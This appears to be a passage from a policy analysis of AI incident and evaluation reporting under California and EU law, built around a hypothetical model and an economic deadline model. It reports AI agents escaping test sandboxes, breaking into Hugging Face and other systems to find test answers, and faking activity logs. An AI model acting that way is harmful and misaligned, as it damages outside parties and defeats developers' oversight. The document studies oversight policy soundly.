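Annual audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, instead compare what a company did with what it had promised to do. At Heron's developer, an auditor could find the dated March score, see that refusals counted as failures, and notice that the spring test schedule lacked an evaluation the company's safety framework called for. But if Heron goes on sale in June and the auditor arrives in December, customers will already have used it for six months.

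A government can also use legal powers to get information instead of waiting for developers to report it. If Heron's developer had skipped its biology test, the European Commission could use its new enforcement powers to run one. Before it gained those powers in August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access. The new powers change the Commission's bargaining position, but its staff still have to know what to ask for.

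Whistleblowers can reveal decisions that leave no test result, such as a manager's instruction to postpone a biology evaluation until after launch. Officials can act on a whistleblower's report without the company's agreement, but they can't control when one arrives. Even with legal protection such as California's, someone has to know about the problem, recognize it as a violation and be willing to risk their career to report it.

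### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Finding a danger is of limited use if nobody responds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, attempts to measure how often companies do. The center's researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

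Most of the findings were not alarming, but the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

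The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignored warnings, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study also doesn't compare outside evaluations with developers' own reports, so it can't show which prompts more action.

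Researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently, which weakens the idea that direct access is enough by itself. An official who receives a developer's scheduled report needs most of the same mechanisms.

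### Access on the company's terms

Supporters of scheduled reports can also point out that evaluators mostly see what developers allow them to see. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but the terms that followed were narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

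If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

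OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's willingness to invite them voluntarily, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. A developer can narrow or end a voluntary program, while a legal duty to report applies whether or not the developer invites evaluators.

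Evaluators may also depend on the companies in less obvious ways. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report might worry about not being invited again. Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are closer still. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before inviting it in. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

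These objections apply mainly to voluntary access. An oversight body with the power to enter a company or run its own tests wouldn't have to negotiate for access, but it would still need people who could understand what they saw.

### Using reports to decide where to look

Inspectors also need a starting point, because a small team from an oversight body could not read everything. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automated first pass selected 9.2 million, about 2%, and another AI system reviewed those. Inspectors could start with the developer's claims about its models and look for evidence that would disprove them.

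Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A scheduled report would require every covered developer to put such claims in writing, including developers that have not invited outside evaluators in. It would also give inspectors a dated version to compare with internal records, so a developer could not easily change its account later.

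The Heron summary gives only a score and a threshold, but that is enough for an inspector to ask for the 200 answers behind the 49%. The inspector would find the 60 refusals within minutes and could then order a test on a version that doesn't refuse. Without the summary, the inspector might not know that the biology test existed.

The possibility of an inspection could also make developers write fuller reports, if getting caught leaving something out has consequences for them. Suppose inspectors examine one of a company's four quarterly summaries each year, chosen at random, and always catch an unlawful omission in it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer that leaves out one bad result faces an expected fine of at most $250,000. A large developer would care far more about the risk of inspectors delaying a release.

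## Where AI development departs from the deadline model

Supporters and critics of checkpoints disagree mostly about things the deadline model assumes. In the model, an agent with nothing to show at the deadline has missed the milestone, and the funder stops paying. The deadline binds the agent, and the second stage can't begin until the first is complete. Senkov wrote about startups and investors, so applying any part of the model to AI is an inference, and some of these inferences are much stronger than others.

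### What silence means

In the deadline model, an agent who has a prototype shows it, so silence is bad news. Under a duty to report dangers, silence is reassuring, because developers of harmless models have nothing to report. But developers who hide a danger are silent too. Suppose that evaluations of 100 models produce a dangerous finding for 20 of them, and that developers hide half of those findings. Officials receive ten reports and hear nothing about the other 90 models, ten of which are dangerous. A model with no report therefore has an 11% chance of being dangerous, down from the 20% that officials would have assumed for any model before the deadline. The silence makes officials less worried about the ten models whose dangers were hidden.

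If p is the share of models with a dangerous finding and h is the share of those findings that developers hide, the chance of danger after silence is

ph / (1 − p(1 − h)).

With p at 20%, the answer is zero if developers hide nothing, 17% if they hide 80% of their findings, and 20% if they hide them all. Officials don't know h, so they can't tell which figure applies.

Now suppose the law requires every developer to submit a completed evaluation, including the results, by the deadline. The same ten developers hold back their dangerous results, and four of the 80 with harmless results are late for innocent reasons. Officials receive 86 evaluations. Ten of the 14 missing ones concern dangerous models, so a model with a missing evaluation now has a 71% chance of being dangerous. Officials also have 14 companies to call instead of 90.

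This second duty is much closer to the deadline model, but a weak evaluation still counts as completed, whereas a computer that doesn't compute fails as a prototype. A developer that would otherwise have disclosed nothing could run an easy test and file the result. To prevent this, the duty has to specify which dangers the evaluation covers and how hard the testers must try.

California's rule falls between the two duties, because a missing summary may only mean that there was no assessment to summarize. The state could reduce this ambiguity by requiring a developer with nothing to summarize to say so in writing. Hiding a bad score would then require a false statement, which the law already punishes. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, false statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer with Heron's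 alarming biology score on file would find it hard to use that exemption.

Waiting also has opposite effects in the two settings. In the deadline model, the first stage is more likely to be complete as time passes, which is good news. In AI development, training adds capability, so the system may become dangerous over time. Suppose that the startup's prototype and the AI model's dangerous capability each arrive at a constant rate, after a year on average. Between the third month and the twelfth, the chance that the startup still has no prototype falls from 78% to 37%, while the chance that the AI model has become dangerous rises from 22% to 63%. Senkov's funder needs only one well-chosen date, but officials can infer little about Heron in June from a clean report in January, so an AI checkpoint has to recur.

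### What follows a bad or missing report

In Senkov's model, the funder stops because continuing would waste its own money. An oversight body doesn't pay for training, so it saves no money by halting it, but it could prevent harm to outsiders, whom the model leaves out. Senkov finds that stopping at the interim deadline never raises the combined payoff of agent and funder and only shifts value from one to the other. Stopping a dangerous AI release could leave society better off overall, so the reason to act on bad news is stronger in AI than in the model.

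The means of acting on a bad result are weaker, at least in California. Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the failures that expose a large developer to a civil penalty: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own safety framework. The list does not include a bad evaluation result. Unless its own framework ruled out the release, a developer could file an honest summary saying that Heron can help a novice make a pathogen, release Heron on schedule, and pay no penalty.

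That leniency gives developers less reason to hide, because they risk little by being honest. In the model, by contrast, admitting a missed milestone ends the funding, so nobody would admit it without a prior commitment. The drawback of leniency is that an honest report may change nothing.

The European Commission can do more, including running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. But a bad report wouldn't automatically trigger any of these steps, whereas in the model it makes the funder stop. Officials in Brussels would have to decide to act, probably over a company's legal objections. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to do anything, and New York's fines will start at about the same level as California's.

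California cut its planned maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the Legislature's analysis. The table compares both figures with the revenue of three hypothetical developers, the smallest of which is at the law's $500 million threshold.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days |
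| $10 billion | $27 million | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 10.5 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is about 11 days of revenue for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Comparing California's fine with a developer's revenue overstates the gain from withholding Heron's score, because the developer would earn most of that revenue either way. The gain is the profit it would lose by disclosing the score. If the report would delay Heron by 30 days, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would deter withholding only if the delay cost the developer less than about $33,000 a day in profit, after allowing for customers who would wait. A large developer would almost certainly lose more.

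Under California's present law, though, the report doesn't delay anything. Withholding it spares the developer some awkward questions, the risk of a leak and perhaps some evidence in a later lawsuit. A fine of $1 million might outweigh all of that if the state were likely to detect the omission. The cap on fines is therefore less absurd than it looks in the table. But it would be far too low if the Legislature gave reports more serious consequences, such as letting officials block a release because of a bad report, so legislators would have to raise the cap at the same time.

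A rule could also rely less on fines by barring a developer from releasing a model, or extending its use inside the company, until officials receive the report. A missing report would then stop the project automatically, so a developer could not protect the project by withholding the report. Officials could still respond flexibly to an honest report of bad news, which matters because a certain and severe penalty would discourage candor.

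### Who picks the date

California's law lets a developer replace the three-month default with another "reasonable" schedule. In the deadline model, an agent with that freedom picks the latest deadline the funder will accept. For the project with a cost-benefit ratio of 0.43, that deadline was 1.34 years, more than twice the 0.60 years that was best for the funder.

Only the funder's power to refuse to start the project restrains Senkov's agent. Cal OES doesn't decide whether Heron's training begins, so the developer doesn't have to offer an early date to get approval. The only limit on the date is the word "reasonable". If the analogy is any guide, a developer under this clause could choose a later date than the agent in the model does, and may be less firmly bound by it.

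Suppose Heron's developer plans to launch in June and tells the state it will report every January and July. Under this reasonable-sounding schedule, the state would learn of the March biology score only after customers had the model, instead of on March 31 under the default schedule. The average wait would also grow from six weeks to three months, but that matters less than the developer knowing its launch date when it proposes the schedule while officials don't.

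A reasonable argument for letting the developer choose the checkpoint date is that it has better information than legislators or officials. In Senkov's formula, the funder's best date moves one for one with the final deadline T. If T is the launch of a rival's product and that launch moves six months closer, the checkpoint should too. Legislators can't keep up with such changes, and officials don't know the launch dates. But the developer also has a reason to move the checkpoint in the opposite direction.

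Lawmakers could use that information without giving up control of the schedule by setting a deadline and letting the developer report sooner. They could also delay any schedule change until after the next report. A developer that received a bad score in mid-March would then still have to file the report due at the end of the month.

### What starts the clock

A calendar date is the simplest trigger and the easiest to enforce. In the deadline model it is also a good indicator of progress, because each stage finishes at a constant rate that both sides know. AI development has no such constant rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to a measure OpenAI had published of how well 13 of its models predict text. The measure, on which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156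 a year after that. At the new pace, it falls as much in three months as it did in 21 months at the old one. These are one company's figures on a dataset drawn from its own code, but they suggest that a quarterly report now spans far more change than a legislator would have expected in 2025.

Faster progress also shifts the best reporting date in opposite directions in the two settings. If each stage of the project with a ratio of 0.43 took half as long on average, with the same spending per year, the ratio would fall to 0.215 and the funder's best date would move from 0.60 years to 1.84 years. The funder can wait longer because a project that is behind can still catch up, but officials watching for a dangerous capability would want to hear sooner because it could arrive sooner.

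Developers can also get around a fixed reporting date by waiting until the day after they file to finish an unfavorable assessment. Reporting triggers tied to the model rather than to a date avoid this problem.

#### Training compute

Laws often set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer has to plan and pay for it and can count it before anyone tests the model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that relying on the threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

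backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the total includes training after the initial stage. A commenter cautions in reply that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold. The threshold may therefore still cover the biggest models while missing many capable ones.

This happened without any cheating, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation and legislators can't specify next year's algorithms in advance. A developer that did want to cheat could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and count only the computation used to train the smaller one. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The lower threshold would cover more models now, but it would also become outdated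 as algorithms improve.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) anticipated part of this. Caputo noted that laws relied on the idea that more capable models come from larger initial training, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before answering. Caputo was right about this weakness in the legal threshold. The paper also cited growing evidence that initial training was reaching its limits, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest otherwise.

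#### Perplexity

A trigger could instead depend on what a model can do. One candidate measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a common yardstick on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each small piece of text, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the correct next piece. The average of −ln p over all the pieces is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

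Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. These limits would restrict development rather than require reporting, but the same thresholds could also trigger reporting requirements. For instance, a rule could require an evaluation within two weeks of a model's loss first falling below a set value. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good gauge of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that a developer can measure it before the model has been trained as an assistant.

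Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it describes a model after its first stage of training, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant.

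*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) presents the figures behind this objection, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A reporting clock set to start at a loss of 0.89 would have started for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a higher loss doesn't show that it isn't.

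Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to keep the first stage small and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica, drawing on the same post, adds that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Both effects should be weaker for a reporting trigger than for a limit, because a developer that crossed the threshold would have to report but not pause.

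In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress a perplexity measure misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A clock based on perplexity would therefore have missed roughly half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

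Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero and so never uses it. A single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones, such as an unusual training objective or a different way of splitting text into pieces, might be hard to classify as cheating. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They still favor a perplexity limit as one measure among several.

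Kaplan also notes that the two companies' loss figures aren't comparable, because each uses its own data and units. Larsen and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. They are probably right, and this is the weakest of the objections. The strongest objection, about reinforcement learning, comes from a competitor of OpenAI but rests largely on OpenAI's own models.

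Kaplan would replace the single number with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. As a reporting trigger, a score for the finished model is easier to avoid than perplexity, because developers routinely measure loss in order to train a model but can put off a capability test or run it half-heartedly. For example, a reporting period that begins when Heron scores 60% on a biology test will not begin if nobody gives Heron the test.

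#### First internal use

The remaining candidate is the day a developer first uses a model for its own work, which would cover models that a release date misses. Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released none of the three by December 5, so a duty tied to release would not yet have produced a report on any of them.

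A developer could game this trigger by calling use a "test". It might apply that label to ten engineers trying Heron on real code, or to a month in which Heron writes training data for its successor. But use leaves traces that a missing evaluation doesn't, such as accounts, logs and computing bills, and many employees would know about it. A precise rule could start the clock when a model's output first goes into a product or into the training of another model.

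First internal use is probably the best of these triggers for a report meant to warn officials early. It works better when backed by a calendar date, because a model can change a great deal after it is first used.

### Whether there are stages at all

The deadline model requires a first stage that ends and a second stage that depends on it. AI training has something like these stages, since reinforcement learning builds on a model that has been through initial training. Companies also treat the start of initial training as a distinct event. Faisal reports that Anthropic postponed it by six weeks for its next model, which would make no sense if training were one continuous process.

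Later training looks less like a project with an end. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but Anthropic scored them at 130, 133 and 140. The most likely explanation is that most of the improvement came from later training on a similar base. If so, later training kept producing new models after initial training had finished. A report due at the end of initial training would have covered the first of the three models but not the gains that followed.

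AI projects also overlap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly helping to build their own next versions. An unfinished Heron might do much of the research for its successor, whereas a startup's prototype doesn't design the finished quantum computer. Heron could begin to cause harm or benefit while its own project is still in the model's second stage.

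Anthropic proposes to track this process with three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these is a milestone that is either complete or incomplete, but an official could follow how they change from quarter to quarter, and the evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could check the readings. This may suit AI better than milestones do, but it doesn't produce the yes-or-no answer that makes the deadline model work by leading to a definite decision.

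AI development also has no clear counterpart to the deadline model's end date, T. In Senkov's model, the funder stops at the interim deadline because too little time remains before T. An AI developer that misses one launch window can aim for another, and its next AI system is already under way.

A rule could create a stage where development has none. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. If the developer also had to complete and report an evaluation before the wait could end, the evaluation would become a true first stage, because the valuable part of the project could not begin without it. Pachocki's limits have a similar structure. However, both are proposals for companies to restrain themselves. A developer could also avoid the rule by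 describing a major round of retraining as a minor update to a model that had already passed.

The table compares the main conditions of the deadline model with conditions in AI development. The design changes are inferences from that comparison, and no law yet combines them.

| Condition | In the model | In AI development | Change that would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of silence | The agent has missed the milestone | There may be no danger, no test or a hidden result | Require a completed evaluation by the date, or a signed statement that there was none |
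| Response to a bad or missing report | The funder stops paying | California can fine a developer for a missing report but has no set response to a bad one, and the EU can investigate and seek changes | Make release and wider internal use wait until the report arrives |
| Choice of date | The agent picks the latest date the funder will accept and is bound by it | California lets the developer choose any "reasonable" schedule | Set a latest date by law, and delay any change until after the next report |
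| Clock | Calendar time, with a constant and known rate of progress | Progress speeds up, and each trigger misses some models | Start at first internal use, with a calendar date as a backstop |
| Stages | Two, in a fixed order, before a final deadline | Training continues after release, and one model helps to build the next | Require an evaluation before internal use, and again after each major round of training |

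## What AI developers have reported, with and without a duty

California's reporting duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on August 2. By December, almost a year of mandatory reporting could be compared with the voluntary period before it. The public now knows a good deal about accidents during AI testing but almost nothing about the scheduled reports that developers owe to oversight bodies, because those reports are confidential and California has not published even a count of them.

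### The voluntary period

Before 2026, developers largely decided for themselves what to publish. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, however, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks by February 2025, when the next summit met in Paris. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had no published framework ten months after the deadline.

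The twelve companies that published frameworks included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty. But publishing a framework reveals no bad news, and some frameworks left out what an oversight body would most want to know. Three of the twelve did not cover when or how often the company would run evaluations, and four set no conditions for halting development.

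Reports on individual models were less regular. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a comparable document, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

Developers had made few promises about what they would tell governments. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to share relevant information with authorities if a model posed a material risk to public safety that it had not reduced. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta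 or xAI.

OpenAI did publish regularly on one subject, its disruption of malicious uses of its models. The institute lists eight such reports between February 2024 and October 2025. These reports help other companies' security teams, but they also show the developer catching someone else's wrongdoing. A developer has less reason to volunteer a report that its model misbehaved in internal tests.

California's law now requires large developers to have frameworks. Under that law or the EU code, a report on a covered model would now be late if it arrived three weeks after release.

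### California's first year

Under California's default schedule, a developer that kept assessing its internal models would have sent Cal OES three summaries by the end of September 2026. If the law covered five such developers, Cal OES would have received 15. The public cannot tell how many summaries it has received or which developers chose a different schedule.

At a hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether any reports had come through the SB 53 portal. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, but gave no number. Snow said only that the office "can receive" the quarterly summaries and that they would help it spot risk patterns that attackers might exploit.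 Snow did not describe any action the state had taken because of a summary.

The lack of a number does not prove that the portal was empty. Bauer-Kahan asked her question during a discussion about incidents, and Snow may have thought she was asking only about those. But the state could publish a count of summaries without naming any company or revealing its secrets.

Even the number of companies that must submit summaries is uncertain. Bauer-Kahan said no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Snow told the committee that the state's cybersecurity center had briefed developers on their duties after the summer's incidents and had scheduled more meetings. The law had been in force for seven months by then, so the briefings may mean some developers were still unsure what it required.

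The yearly reports that begin in 2027 will not settle this question, because they will leave out the summaries. They may also contain little detail, since the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

Outsiders have had more success with the law's public duties. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). It said the new model had crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI rejects that reading of its framework.

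Whoever is right, the Midas Project could make its case only because the law requires developers to publish their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about following them. The summaries are confidential, so watchdogs cannot compare them with the frameworks. State officials are the only outsiders who can check the summaries, and they have not said whether they do.

### What the EU has asked for

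The EU's AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list.

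In October, Euronews published more detail in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their models, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

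The AI Office's requests to companies are the clearest public sign that an oversight body wanted more information than developers had volunteered. They aren't evidence that compulsion worked, because the companies' answers are not public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that on November 16 the AI Office updated an advisory forum on its enforcement work. The office has not released figures that would show whether its requests produced new test results.

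The office may also face a legal challenge. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that some of the models that broke loose were unreleased prototypes. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report to the EU during the period when an early warning would have been most useful.

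OpenAI's behavior shows how unclear the duty to report is. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case in which the company may have reported more than the Act required. But in the "RubyGems" case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

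### Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began as a safety evaluation. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to look for them.

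The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for the August hearing, dates the intrusion to July 9–13 and cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, then announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

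OpenAI therefore disclosed its part in the attack eight days after it ended, without a law compelling it to. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and had evidence that investigators might have traced back to OpenAI, so the case does not show what OpenAI would have disclosed if its models had broken in unnoticed.

California's duty to report incidents did not apply. Snow told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold", and a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The attack did not kill or injure anyone. In an earlier analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly noted that legislators had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm.

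The law's category for models that deceive their developers might have come closer to covering the attack, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests may not have applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether it did would have been open to dispute.

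OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. Officials may therefore have learned a good deal about the attack through channels that leave no public record.

The earlier warning signs matter more for checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack. Huxiu reports that staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during testing and let training continue. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, doesn't show how OpenAI responded. It covered only June 26 to July 13, and Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem.

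If OpenAI was reporting to California at the end of each calendar quarter, it owed a summary around June 30, after the first signs and nine days before the intrusion. A good summary might have led an official to ask what the agents were doing. But OpenAI would have been required to mention the activity only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use, and officials would have needed to read the summary almost at once to ask before the intrusion. Whether OpenAI filed anything that month is not public.

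### Anthropic's cases and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test logs, where it found the first three of its four break-ins. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threat policy at Anthropic, explained at the August hearing that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside partner running the tests had left the connection open. The affected organizations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Anthropic stopped the tests, notified the organizations and published the cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

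That disclosure was quick, but it depended on another company's accident. The logs already contained the evidence, but a duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have required Anthropic to read them. Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It had published the case by September 9, within about six weeks of finding it but more than seven months after it happened.

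An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a broad California or EU duty to report incidents would not have guaranteed Australia a warning, because those reports go to authorities there. A government whose systems are the target can depend on the developer's goodwill or on another government to pass on the news.

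OpenAI's agents also took over a German website in May. The public learned of it in September, when Reuters linked the incident to OpenAI. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

The table sets out the dates. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts named above.

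| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to authorities | Publication | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | — | By September 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, German website | May | — | — | September | Reuters |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | — | Australian government learned in September | By mid-October | — |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 9–13, with irregular activity from May | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI by July 21 | EU notified, date not public; no report due in California | July 16 and July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
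| Anthropic, first three cases | — | Late July | — | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | — | — | AI Office aware, but no formal report | — | — |

Public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack took days, while the other cases with a known start date took months. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and had strong reasons to talk about it. With so few cases, the difference may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that developers disclose fastest when someone else could report the incident first.

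The cases also show that a developer's silence is weak evidence that it has had no incidents. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and others had not revealed similar events, which did not mean there had been none. Within about two months, Google and Meta had both confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

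### Proposals to widen incident reporting

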